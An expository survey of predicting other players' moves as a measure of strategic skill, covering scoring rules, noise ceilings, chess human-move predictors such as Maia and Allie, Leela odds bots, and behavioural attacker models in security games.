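# Predicting Other Players' Moves in Games as a Measure of Strategic Skill

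## What counterpart prediction measures

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Chess, poker, auctions, price negotiations and the planning of patrols against smugglers are all games in this sense. Doing well in a game takes at least two abilities, anticipating what the others will do and choosing well given that expectation. Counterpart prediction tests only anticipation. Someone predicts another participant's choice before it is revealed, and a scorer then compares the prediction with the choice. A counterpart is anyone whose choices affect one's own result, whether partner or opponent.

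### Event forecasts, win rates and the space between them

Event forecasting is the cleanest existing test of foresight. Forecasters give probabilities for questions such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June, and once the answer is known, a formula called a scoring rule scores each forecast. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that forecasters score better the more probability they gave to what happened. This score isolates judgement well because the forecaster has no hand to play and no moves to calculate. But unlike an opponent in a game, the central bank gains nothing from surprising the forecaster and does not respond to the forecaster's earlier actions.

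A win rate measures play against a counterpart, but it doesn't isolate the ability to predict that counterpart's moves. A chess player can win by foreseeing replies, calculating further ahead or knowing more openings, or because the opponent blundered. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) sorts 84 groups of chess studies by what they evaluated and treats playing strength, move quality and likeness to human play as separate dimensions. It also doesn't count good moves as evidence of planning. The gap between winning and predicting is even wider for programs trained through self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves without learning from human games. Such programs can beat people whose habits they have never had to predict.

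A win rate does not distinguish a player who lacks knowledge of the opponent from one who cannot use it. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models play over 40,000 matches of computer-generated betting games, dealing each hand twice with the seats swapped to reduce luck. On 20 of the games, they also set models against fixed strategy programs, sometimes describing the program's strategy in the rulebook. Knowing the strategy improved results by about 0.72 chips a game (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30), compared with a gap of roughly three chips between the best and worst models. Five of the games were small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could grade play from 0 (the worst possible reply to the program) to 1 (the best). When the models knew the strategy, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.71 to 1.01, with the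 excess over 1 due to sampling error. The score of Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, stayed at 0.53. The two stronger models therefore fell short mainly because they did not know the opponent's strategy, while Llama could not use that knowledge when it had it.

Counterpart prediction falls between these measures. It still involves another player with their own aims, but it scores only how well someone predicts that player's moves. In practice it takes three forms.

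Researchers can show a predictor a recorded game and ask what the player did next. This takes few resources and tests every predictor on the same decisions, but the predictions cannot affect the game.

A predictor can also forecast while playing. The forecast informs the predictor's own move, which affects what the counterpart does next. A player in this position usually builds an opponent model, meaning any representation of how a particular counterpart plays that can be used to predict its actions.

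The target can also be the preference or intention behind an action, such as which item a negotiator cares about most or whether an ally intends to keep a promise. Most AI systems infer observable outcomes, not motives, according to *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*. Predictions about motives are harder to score because someone has to know the true motive. Experimenters usually solve this by assigning preferences to the players or by using artificial opponents whose internal state they can read.

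*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) studies language models in a repeated hide-and-seek game. In each round, a player makes a forecast from the history of play, works out the best reply, acts and receives a payoff. Each step can fail separately, and live results alone would not have revealed the weaknesses the paper found in two models. After training on archived games, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, earned higher payoffs in live play. But its forecast error on six recorded matches was 0.131, about two and a half times the error from always answering 50% (0.052). GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions, and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied the opponent's true beliefs, but it could not reliably infer those beliefs from the history.

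### The vocabulary of play

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the terms used to describe how well someone plays. A win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the others do; against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. In any two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. This guarantee no longer holds with more players or partly shared interests.

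An equilibrium player doesn't predict its counterpart's moves. Exploitation means departing from equilibrium play to profit from a counterpart's mistakes, so it requires some idea of what those mistakes are. This carries a risk, measured by exploitability, which is how much a strategy would lose against an opponent who responds to it perfectly. Regret is the payoff of the best available play minus the payoff actually obtained, so a player who ties every round against someone who always plays rock has a regret of 1 per round. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that language models did nearly this while correctly predicting rock. They describe this as having literal theory of mind (predicting others) without functional theory of mind (adapting well to them).

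In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured the average score of 43 programs and how each did against its toughest opponent, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Most of the programs were hand-written for two competitions in the early 2000s. A program that always plays rock lost 610 points a match on average, and all 1,000 to its toughest opponent. Uniform random play averaged exactly 0. Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, averaged +288 and lost fewer than 4 points a match to its toughest opponent. It extends an earlier winner that keeps several predictors of the opponent's next move and derives a series of replies from each one, including replies to an opponent that is second-guessing it.

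Programs that predict their opponents tend to become predictable themselves. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to guess each program's next move. For the competition entrants, it was right between 48% and 94% of the time, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. Phasenbott, one of the entrants, had an average return of +232 but lost 112 to its worst opponent. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither average return nor exploitability is enough alone, so they subtract exploitability from average return, which ranks Phasenbott behind four programs with lower average returns.

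### Scoring a forecast

Move-matching accuracy is the share of decisions in which the predicted move is the one the player made. It is easy to read but ignores most of the forecast, since a 51% and a 99% probability of rock count the same. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the move the player made. A forecaster who gave that move 50% has a loss of 0.69, one who gave it 5% has a loss of 3.00, and one who gave it zero has an infinite loss. The average loss is lowest for a forecaster who states the true probabilities, so forecasters have no reason to report probabilities they don't believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. The Brier score, which squares the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for the move made, 0 for the rest), is also strictly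 proper.

Researchers who model human play have not agreed on a score. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) rejected plain accuracy because it considers only which action gets the highest probability, and used likelihood, which ranks models on a given data set exactly as log loss does. d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, listed seven losses in common use and asked which of them meet some minimal demands:

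- If one forecast is at least as close to the truth as another on every action, and closer on at least one, it must get the better score. They require this both on the data at hand and on average over new data, which makes two axioms.
- Collecting more observations with the same frequencies must not change the score.
- If the data move closer to a fixed forecast, its score must improve.
- A forecast that matches the observed frequencies exactly must score zero.

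D'Eon and colleagues illustrate the failures with examples. Suppose six of ten people defect and four cooperate. A forecast of 60/40 has an error rate of 0.48, while a forecast that everybody defects has 0.40, so error rate rewards overstating the probability of the most likely action. Log-based losses become infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to an action that someone takes. If 100 people split 1/19/80 over three actions, a forecast of 0/20/80 gets an infinite loss, the same as a forecast of 0/100/0. This is a serious problem for testing equilibrium predictions, which often give some actions zero probability. The Brier score gives the 60/40 forecast 0.48 on data that match it perfectly and a better 0.36 on data split 90/10. Of the seven losses, only squared L2 error, the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies, passes every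 test, and d'Eon and colleagues recommend it.

The recommendation affects only how one interprets the score, because squared L2 error and the Brier score always rank two forecasts in the same order on the same data. The argument for it also assumes many observations of the same decision. A player in a live match sees each situation about once, and with a single observation squared L2 error equals the Brier score.

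### Baselines and the noise ceiling

A prediction score needs two reference points. The baseline is the score of a naive rule, such as giving every action equal probability. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given that people vary their choices in identical situations. If the score is a loss, lower is better, so this limit is a floor.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, combined the two into a single fraction, which reached print in the *Journal of Political Economy* as *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022):

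completeness = (baseline error − model's error) ÷ (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table. For each game, the table predicts the most common action in one part of the sample, and they test that prediction on the rest. With enough people per game, no rule based only on the payoffs can do noticeably better.

They applied this to 23,137 first moves in 486 games with three actions a side. Guessing at random gets two thirds of the moves wrong. In the games where no action is plainly inferior to another, the lookup table got 41% wrong, so even an ideal predictor would miss about four moves in ten. A standard behavioural model, in which players differ in how many steps they reason about each other's thinking, got 49% wrong and was therefore 68% complete. In a second group of games, where no step of that reasoning leads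 to the outcome with the highest joint payoff, the model got 44% wrong and the table 34%, which made the model 67% complete. In a third group, where one action stands out as the best reply to a random opponent, the model got 28% wrong and the table 27%, which made the model 97% complete. The model's accuracy of 51% in the first group and 56% in the second therefore reflected about the same skill.

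The floor can also lie very close to the baseline. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to write down sequences imitating a fair coin, then tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25. The lookup table reached 0.2441, and the better of two published theories reached 0.2492, or 14% of the possible gain. The sequences were therefore only slightly predictable. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), a study of 108 rock-paper-scissors matches among nine people, also starts from the finding that human sequences are not perfectly random.

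*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise at a larger scale, with 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-by-two games. Equilibrium predictions were 24% complete, a good behavioural model 82%, and a version whose parameters vary with the game 97%. The gain from 82% to 97% came more from modelling how hard people find it to pick their own best reply than from modelling how well they guess the other side's move. The upper reference point was a neural network, not a lookup table. A network may miss regularities, so the best achievable accuracy may be higher than the network's, and I would read the 97% as an upper estimate. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives a similar caution about several findings of near-complete models, because algorithms with more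 data might outperform them.

The ceiling depends on what the predictor knows. In a separate test, Fudenberg and colleagues predicted how people value lotteries, meaning the lowest sure payment each person said they would prefer over a given lottery. When they sorted people into three groups by their answers about five other lotteries, the lowest achievable error dropped from about 65.6 to 55.5. Similarly, someone who has watched a particular counterpart for fifty rounds has a higher ceiling than someone who sees only the payoffs. Researchers also normally calculate a theory's completeness using its best-fitting parameters, which they find by looking at the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that averages over the parameter values a theory allows, which lowers the scores of theories that allow many badly fitting values. This is closer to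 the position of a player, who has to commit to a forecast beforehand.

### When the better forecaster loses

Suppose an opponent plays at random, choosing rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Forecaster A gives 90% to rock and 5% to each of the others. Forecaster B gives 33% to rock, 34% to paper and 33% to scissors. A's average log loss is half of −ln 0.90 plus half of −ln 0.05, or 1.55, and B's is 1.10. A forecaster who gives the true frequencies gets 1.04, the lowest possible average.

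If each player plays the best response to their own forecast, A plays paper and B plays scissors. Paper's expected payoff is the chance of rock minus the chance of scissors, which is 0.85 in A's forecast. In B's forecast, scissors has an expected payoff of 0.34 − 0.33 = 0.01, compared with 0 for paper and −0.01 for rock.

| | Forecast (rock/paper/scissors) | Log loss | Squared L2 error | Move played | Gain per round | Regret |
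|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90/5/5 | 1.55 | 0.240 | paper | +0.25 | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 33/34/33 | 1.10 | 0.043 | scissors | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| True frequencies | 50/25/25 | 1.04 | 0 | paper | +0.25 | 0 |
| Equilibrium player | none | – | – | each a third of the time | 0 | 0.25 |

B is the better forecaster by both probability scores but has the lowest payoff, because the payoff depends only on which of three replies a forecast recommends. If B had moved one percentage point from paper to rock, the log loss would have improved by less than 0.01, but the payoff would have risen from −0.25 to +0.25. Move-matching accuracy favours A here (50% against 25%), but only because A correctly identified the most likely move. It does not penalise A's extreme overconfidence.

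Neither forecast is good, since putting a third on each move has a log loss of 1.099, slightly better than B's 1.101. But better forecasts can have the same problem. A forecast of 44/22/34 has a log loss of 1.06, about two thirds of the way from that baseline to the lowest possible loss, yet the best response to it is rock, which breaks even and earns less than A's move.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) explains that the payoff from best-responding to a forecast is a proper scoring rule. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) includes a proof of the converse, that every proper rule is the loss from acting optimally on the forecast in some decision problem. Log loss therefore corresponds to a decision, but not the one a rock-paper-scissors player faces. All proper rules give the true probabilities the best expected score, but they can rank other forecasts differently. If our two forecasters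 earned 4 for a win with scissors and nothing else changed, B's scissors would gain 0.50 a round and A, still playing paper, would gain 0.25. The main argument for keeping log loss despite the rock-paper-scissors example is that it does not depend on the stakes, whereas a payoff score grades a forecast for one set of them.

A sufficiently accurate forecast does protect the player who uses it. In the example, paper is the best reply to any forecast within eight percentage points of the truth on every move. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) makes the general point that a player whose model of the opponent is slightly off does only slightly worse, even when playing a full best response to that model. How fast the benefit shrinks as the model becomes less accurate depends on how the player uses it. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020)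 compared two planning algorithms in a simplified real-time strategy game, and an accurate opponent model helped both. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible continuations, usually still gained from a quite inaccurate model. A planner that evolves whole sequences of its own actions lost the benefit so quickly that assuming an opponent who never moves could be the safer choice. Knowing the payoffs also matters. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) describes a player who cannot see the payoff table and may lose most rounds despite fitting the opponent's moves, because two different tables can fit the same moves but require different replies.

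### What to ask of each case

Prediction tasks differ in whether the predictor also plays. An onlooker guessing moves from a database has nothing at stake and can focus on the guess alone. A player must also use the prediction to choose a move, and being asked to predict may change how they play.

The opponent in the example keeps playing rock half the time no matter what A does. A real opponent might notice that A always plays paper and switch to scissors, and A would then lose every round. Acting on a forecast can therefore make it wrong, which limits what any accuracy score can mean against opponents who adapt.

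The example shows that more accurate predictions don't always lead to better results, but how often this happens has to be measured. Research on security games uses a measure called predictive reliability, which is how often, across tests, the model that predicts better also yields the strategy that performs better. If this value were near one half, choosing between strategies by prediction score would be no better than tossing a coin.

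## Chess: predicting human moves from recorded games

In chess research, the predictor is usually a program that guesses the moves in finished games between two people. Researchers have plenty of data because the website Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings. A rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three quarters of their games. The average rating on Lichess was 1525 in 2020, and one player in ten was rated above 2000. Some chess programs can beat any human, so researchers can also test whether programs that play well predict human moves well.

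### Maia and the engines

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduces Maia, a predictor of human moves adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess through self-play. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of who will win, called the value. A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. Maia keeps the network but trains it on human games from Lichess to predict the move the human played instead of the best one. It does no search and predicts the move with the highest probability.

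The researchers trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. That many games would be enough to take Leela Chess Zero, the open-source version of AlphaZero, from random moves to superhuman strength. They tested the networks on 10,000 further games per band, leaving out each player's first five moves, which people often memorize, and any move made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. About 500,000 positions per band remained.

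Accuracy ranged from 46%, when the 1900 network predicted 1100-rated players, to 52.9%, when it predicted players in its own band. Every network did best close to the band it had trained on, usually one band higher. The engines showed no such peak. Stockfish, a traditional search engine, matched 33% to 41% of human moves, depending on how far ahead it could look and whom it was predicting. The version that looked furthest ahead predicted even fairly weak players best. The best Leela version reached 46%, and a weaker one matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Chess sites limit engines' search so that ordinary people can beat them. These results suggest that an engine weakened this way loses as often as a weak human but makes different mistakes.

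### Why search lowered the accuracy

When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia a short tree search, its accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points. The likely reason lies in how this kind of search chooses what to explore. It repeatedly plays out a line from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

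P is the probability the network gives the move, Q is the average result of the lines tried after it so far, and c is a constant that sets how much P counts. P matters most at first, but as visits to a move accumulate, the second term shrinks and Q counts for more. The choice therefore shifts from the move a human would probably play towards the move that works best. When the search ends, the program plays the move it visited most.

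Suppose a 1100-rated player can take a pawn with a natural-looking move that loses a knight two moves later. Many players in Maia's training games made similar mistakes, so the network gives the capture a 60% probability. A search finds that the capture loses the knight and chooses a quieter move. That move is better, but it is the wrong prediction, because the player overlooks the loss and takes the pawn.

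Search can still help if it stays close to the human policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) added 50 playouts of search to Maia and varied c, with lower values giving Q more weight. For 1900-rated players, accuracy rose from 53.2% without search to 54.3% at c = 2, then fell to 52.4% at c = 0.5. For 1100-rated players, the best gain was 0.2 points, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points at c = 0.5. With some settings that improved prediction, the network also won over 90% of games against itself without search. The 2020 result therefore holds for search that strays far from the human policy, which happens sooner with weaker players. The group also applied the idea to the board game Diplomacy.

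### From Maia-2 to the current models

Nine separate networks can make inconsistent forecasts, for example that 1200-rated players will find a move, 1300-rated players will miss it and 1400-rated players will find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs, since people may play differently against a stronger opponent. Its accuracy averaged 53.25% across three skill groups, against 51.39% for the best of the original networks tested. Perplexity, which converts log loss into the number of equally likely moves that would leave the same uncertainty, fell from 4.67 to 4.07. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original networks.

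Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treated a game as a text whose words are moves, and trained Allie, a network similar to a language model, on 91 million games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, used board positions instead. Their model, Maia-3, receives the current position and the seven before it, and represents each of the 64 squares separately. They compared the models on the same test set of 884,049 positions from blitz games (about three to five minutes per player) that people played on Lichess in 2022.

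| Model | Parameters (millions) | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the band nearest the player's rating | 92 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI never designed for chess, scored 53.7% on the same positions, ahead of Maia-2.

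Part of the improvement since Maia-2 comes from using the earlier moves of the game. A perfect player needs only the current position, but past moves show what a person is planning. Monroe and colleagues found a substantial gain from adding seven past positions and no significant further gain from adding 31. In *Otter* (2026), a version limited to the current position scored 47.61%, and the full model, which also uses game history and timing, scored 55.23%. The paper compares this with the 53.25% published for Maia-2, but that figure comes from different test data, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

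The newest predictor, described in Dziwniel and Lu's *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (November 2026), extends the Maia-3 design with both players' remaining time, the time control and the pace of recent moves. On positions from May 2026 selected by Maia-3's rules, it matched 57.88% of human moves, compared with 57.46% for Maia-3. On all 1.49 million test positions, including very fast games and time scrambles, it matched 56.79% and Maia-3 matched 55.45%. The lead grew to 4.9 points when a player had less than 5% of the starting time left. Shuffling the clock information between positions removed 4.3 of those points, so the lead in these positions comes mostly from the clock information and not from differences in training.

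Engine evaluations improve predictions of the strongest players' moves. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's 16 most probable moves and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. On blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Between 2500 and 2800, log loss improved by less than 1%. Below 2500 the model had no engine evaluations, so the study did not test whether they help there. Carlson also trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with the engine scores and one without. The one without them improved on Maia-3's log loss by only about half a percent, so the gain came from the engine scores.

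Cheating could produce the same pattern, since an engine is good at predicting the moves of people who secretly use one. Most of the raw data above 3000 came from bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed them, but some engine users may have escaped detection. Results from Go make this explanation less likely. Search evidence gave no real gain for amateurs there and improved log loss by about 2% for professionals. The gain was similar in games from 2014–15, before strong Go programs existed, and in games from 2025.

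### A claimed improvement of 25%

In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) claimed a much larger advance, of 25%. They wrote small programs that track how far a game follows textbook advice such as controlling the centre, developing pieces early and castling, and trained simple classifiers on the output. The data were 5,000 rapid games between players rated 1200 to 1600, cut off after the opening. For a fair comparison, they also retrained Maia on openings. The classifiers scored about 80% to 84% and Maia 47% to 53%.

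These percentages measure different tasks. Maia has to pick one move out of all the legal ones. The classifiers predict whether the player chose a single candidate move, and the researchers balanced their data between chosen and unchosen moves, so random guessing would be right half the time. In a position with 20 legal moves, a classifier that is wrong about 17% of candidates would wrongly accept about three of the 19 moves the player rejected, so it would often fail to single out one move. When Skidanov and colleagues estimated how likely each move was, which is closer to Maia's task, they could not match Maia. The study therefore does not show better move prediction than Maia's, and it provides no evidence about play after the opening.

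### How close is the noise ceiling?

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) puts the noise ceiling for amateur chess players far below 100%. This ceiling is difficult to measure because the lookup tables that Fudenberg and colleagues used for simple games need many people facing the same decision, and most chess positions after the opening occur only once.

Increasing Maia-3 from 5 to 23 million parameters raised its accuracy by 1.2 points, and increasing it to 79 million added another 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size also helped little, though they attributed this to a shortage of games. These small gains suggest that larger networks of the same kind, given the same inputs, will not go much beyond 57% on the shared test.

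The clock is the best example of a useful new input. Earlier researchers excluded moves made in time trouble as too random, but many of these moves are predictable. In Dziwniel and Lu's controlled comparison of two smaller models, the one with clock information matched 59.1% of moves made with under 5% of the time left, compared with 54.8% of moves made with over half the time left. The model without clock information also did better in time trouble than when players had plenty of time.

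Knowing who is playing may also raise the maximum accuracy of predictions, but the evidence is mixed. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), fine-tuning Maia-2 to individual players raised average accuracy by only 0.5%. Carlson cites earlier work that raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points per player, but the method needed at least 5,000 games from each player and failed at around 1,000, so the practical limit is often how much data exists on one person.

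Current scores are best read as lower bounds on the highest accuracy possible. Maia-2 (2024) scored 52.0% on the shared test, five percentage points below what Maia-3 reached two years later.

### What the onlooker is spared

The players in a recorded game are trying to beat each other, not the program predicting their moves. A player who disguises an attack may cause a wrong prediction by accident, but nobody drops a favourite opening because Maia predicts it. The program's network stays fixed throughout the test, so a wrong prediction on move 15 does not change the prediction on move 16, which starts from the true position. The program's only information about the individual player is the rating and, in newer models, recent moves and the clock.

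Move-matching accuracy also gives every move the same weight. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that all their models predicted moves more accurately when one move was clearly best, such as recapturing a piece, and less accurately when the human blundered. An opponent would gain most from foreseeing the blunders, so a high score can come largely from predictions that would be of little use in a game.

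### Playing with a model of human moves

Versions of Allie that predicted human moves about equally well differed widely in playing strength. Zhang and colleagues put several versions on Lichess, where they played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. One version, which drew its moves at random from the network's forecast, had an accuracy of 55.7% and performed like a 2136-rated player against opponents rated around 2500. Another added a search whose length depended on the network's prediction of how long a human would think. Its accuracy was 55.9%, and it performed like a 2528-rated player against the same level of opponent. A version with a fixed amount of search also scored 55.9% and performed at 2318. A few blunders hardly affect the share of matched moves but can lose the game. Since accuracy was almost constant, the experiment can't show whether better prediction produces better results.

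Team chess offers a more direct test. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong engines with Maia 1100, which stood in for a weak human partner. In one variant, a coin toss before every move decided which partner made it. In the other, hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece and the weak one chose a move for a piece of that type. The opposing team was always Leela with an identical Maia.

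The most successful engine in the coin-toss game used models of all the other players to look two half-moves ahead, averaged over the possible coin tosses and chose the move with the best expected winning chances. It scored 66.5% of the points, counting draws as half, but only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. By the usual measure, its moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing 1.37 percentage points of winning chances each, compared with 1.16. But they led the opposing Maia to make larger errors (4.21 points a move) than the engine's own Maia made (3.37). In hand and brain, the best engine was Maia with a tree search added, which scored about 60% but almost never beat Leela in ordinary chess.

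These results depended on how well the model fitted the partner. The strong engine's median score fell to 53.3% when Hamade and colleagues replaced the weak partner with models of 23 individual Lichess players and the engine relied on a generic Maia of similar rating. It still won clearly with 18 of the 23. When the partner was a version of Stockfish weakened to Maia's level, engines designed to play with Maia lost. This is the best evidence in chess that a better model of a counterpart brings better results. Its main weakness is that every player was a program. In the main test, the engine's model of its partner was the partner program itself, and no one could have such an exact model of a person.

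In odds games against people, the stronger side starts without a piece. An engine that assumes perfect replies barely distinguishes between losing positions, even if people would find one much harder to play against. Leela's developers have trained networks for these games. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated some of the training games, explained in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the network plays a piece down against a human-like network and the two never switch colours. The odds network therefore learns odds play for one side and human play for the other, which the search can use when it evaluates replies.

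*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) lists 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses for Leela in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, with Leela playing without one of its rooks. *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that a bot that gave up its queen for a knight scored over 86% in its first 300 blitz games against strong players, most of them international masters. According to *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the best earlier result by an engine in official knight-odds matches at a particular time control was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses against grandmasters.

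It is unclear how much of this comes from predicting human replies. The odds, opponents and time controls differ between these results, and blitz gives people little time to find the right defence. The networks also learned general lessons, such as avoiding even exchanges when behind. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, writing in the thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), argued that this helps against any opponent. He reported that in the project's tests the odds bots did far better than normal engines against bots trained on human games, and that the advantage was probably smaller against traditional engines. One would expect that difference if modelling human play helps. A comment on *some data from leelapieceodds* also suggests that it does: an earlier version of the bot played worse beyond about 1,000 playouts, because deeper search refuted its own best tries. Those tries could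 still have worked against a person who missed the refutation.

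## Security games: predicting human attackers

The results from chess don't show how much predicting people helps to beat them. Research on security games has tested this directly. In these games a defender has too few guards to protect everything, and an attacker chooses where to strike. The defender commits to a randomised patrol, for example one that guards a certain airport terminal 30% of the time. Researchers assume that the attacker has watched long enough to learn these probabilities but doesn't know where the guards will be on a given day. Several security agencies have used systems that compute patrols this way. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reports that most of these systems modelled attackers as perfectly rational, always choosing the option with the highest expected value.

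### Models of imperfect attackers

The quantal response model drops that assumption. Attackers still favour better options, but they sometimes choose worse ones:

probability of choosing option j = exp(λ × value of j) ÷ sum of exp(λ × value of k) over all options k

An option's value is the attacker's expected payoff from choosing it, given how often the defender guards it. When λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches the perfectly rational one.

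Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the expected value with a weighted sum:

w₁ × chance of meeting a guard + w₂ × reward for success + w₃ × penalty for being caught

The data came from an online game in which each player attacks one of eight targets protected by three guards. Fitting the model to the choices of 33 people who played ten rounds gave weights of −9.85 for guarding, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Ten percentage points of extra guarding therefore deterred people about as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points, in a game with payoffs between −10 and 10. On 100 other versions of the game, the weighted model's forecast was statistically compatible with people's choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for plain quantal response.

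### From forecast to patrol

Attackers see the patrol before they choose a target, so every change to the patrol changes the forecast of where they will attack. The defender needs a model that gives the probability of an attack on each target for any possible patrol. A computer then searches for the patrol with the lowest expected loss. For each target, it multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that the target is unguarded and by the damage, then adds up the results.

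Suppose one guard protects two targets worth 8 and 3 to the attacker. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and an attacker who is caught gets nothing. Against a perfectly rational attacker, the defender should make both targets equally attractive by guarding the more valuable one 73% of the time. The two behavioural models lead to different patrols. The table uses the weights above and, for quantal response, a λ of 0.76 that researchers had estimated from the same online game.

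| Patrol built for | Time on the larger target | Loss to a quantal response attacker | Loss to a weighted-model attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational attacker | 73% | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Quantal response attacker | 78% | 2.11 | 2.33 |
| Weighted-model attacker | 68% | 2.35 | 2.12 |

Quantal response attackers often pick the worse target by mistake, so the defender does better by guarding the larger target so heavily that it becomes the worse one. Weighted-model attackers fear guards so much that most avoid the larger target even when it would give them a higher payoff, so the defender can guard it less. Using the right model reduces the defender's loss by about 0.07 and using the wrong one increases it by about 0.15, so a defender would have to be roughly 70% sure that a model is right before using it.

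The defender can also plan patrols without predicting the attackers' choices. A method called MATCH limits how much the defender loses when attackers depart from their best choice, in proportion to how much the attackers themselves lose by departing. It had beaten patrols based on plain quantal response. When Nguyen and colleagues compared it with patrols based on the weighted model, the weighted model did significantly better in 13 of 22 games and worse in one. The advantage shrank to five games against three after they gave MATCH the same weights and used the weighted model to tune it. In this game, a much better predictor produced better patrols, but MATCH did nearly as well when it used information from that predictor.

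### The network experiment

*Beware the Soothsayer* (Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the more accurate model reliably gives the better patrol. The researchers recruited 551 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and kept the 394 who finished every round and never chose a route that was certain to be guarded. Each person attacked 15 small networks resembling road maps, picking a route in each from one of two starting points to one of three destinations worth 3, 5 and 8 points. They received nothing if a guard was on the route. They earned $1.50 plus a cent per point, and learned their results only at the end, so they could not adapt from round to round. The researchers had generated 300 networks and kept those where the rival models' patrols differed most.

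Eight groups of participants each faced a different set of patrols. The first group faced a cautious patrol, which minimises the attacker's best expected payoff and so needs no model of the attacker. Ford and colleagues fitted four models to this group's choices: quantal response, the weighted model, and two extensions that also include the length of a route and how connected its junctions are. Four new groups faced the patrols based on these models. The researchers then refitted three of the models to the choices of one of these four groups, and tested the new patrols on the last three groups.

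Most routes attracted almost nobody, so the average error over all routes was about 3% for every model. Ford and colleagues instead used the largest error on any route, and the largest and average errors on routes that at least 10% of people chose. They calculated predictive reliability as follows:

1. Take one network, one error measure and one group's choices as test data.
2. Measure each model's error on the test data, leaving out any model that was fitted to those data or whose patrol the group faced.
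3. Correlate these errors with the payoffs that the models' own patrols earned against the groups that faced them.
4. Count the result as a success if the correlation is below −0.70, meaning that lower error went strongly with higher payoff.

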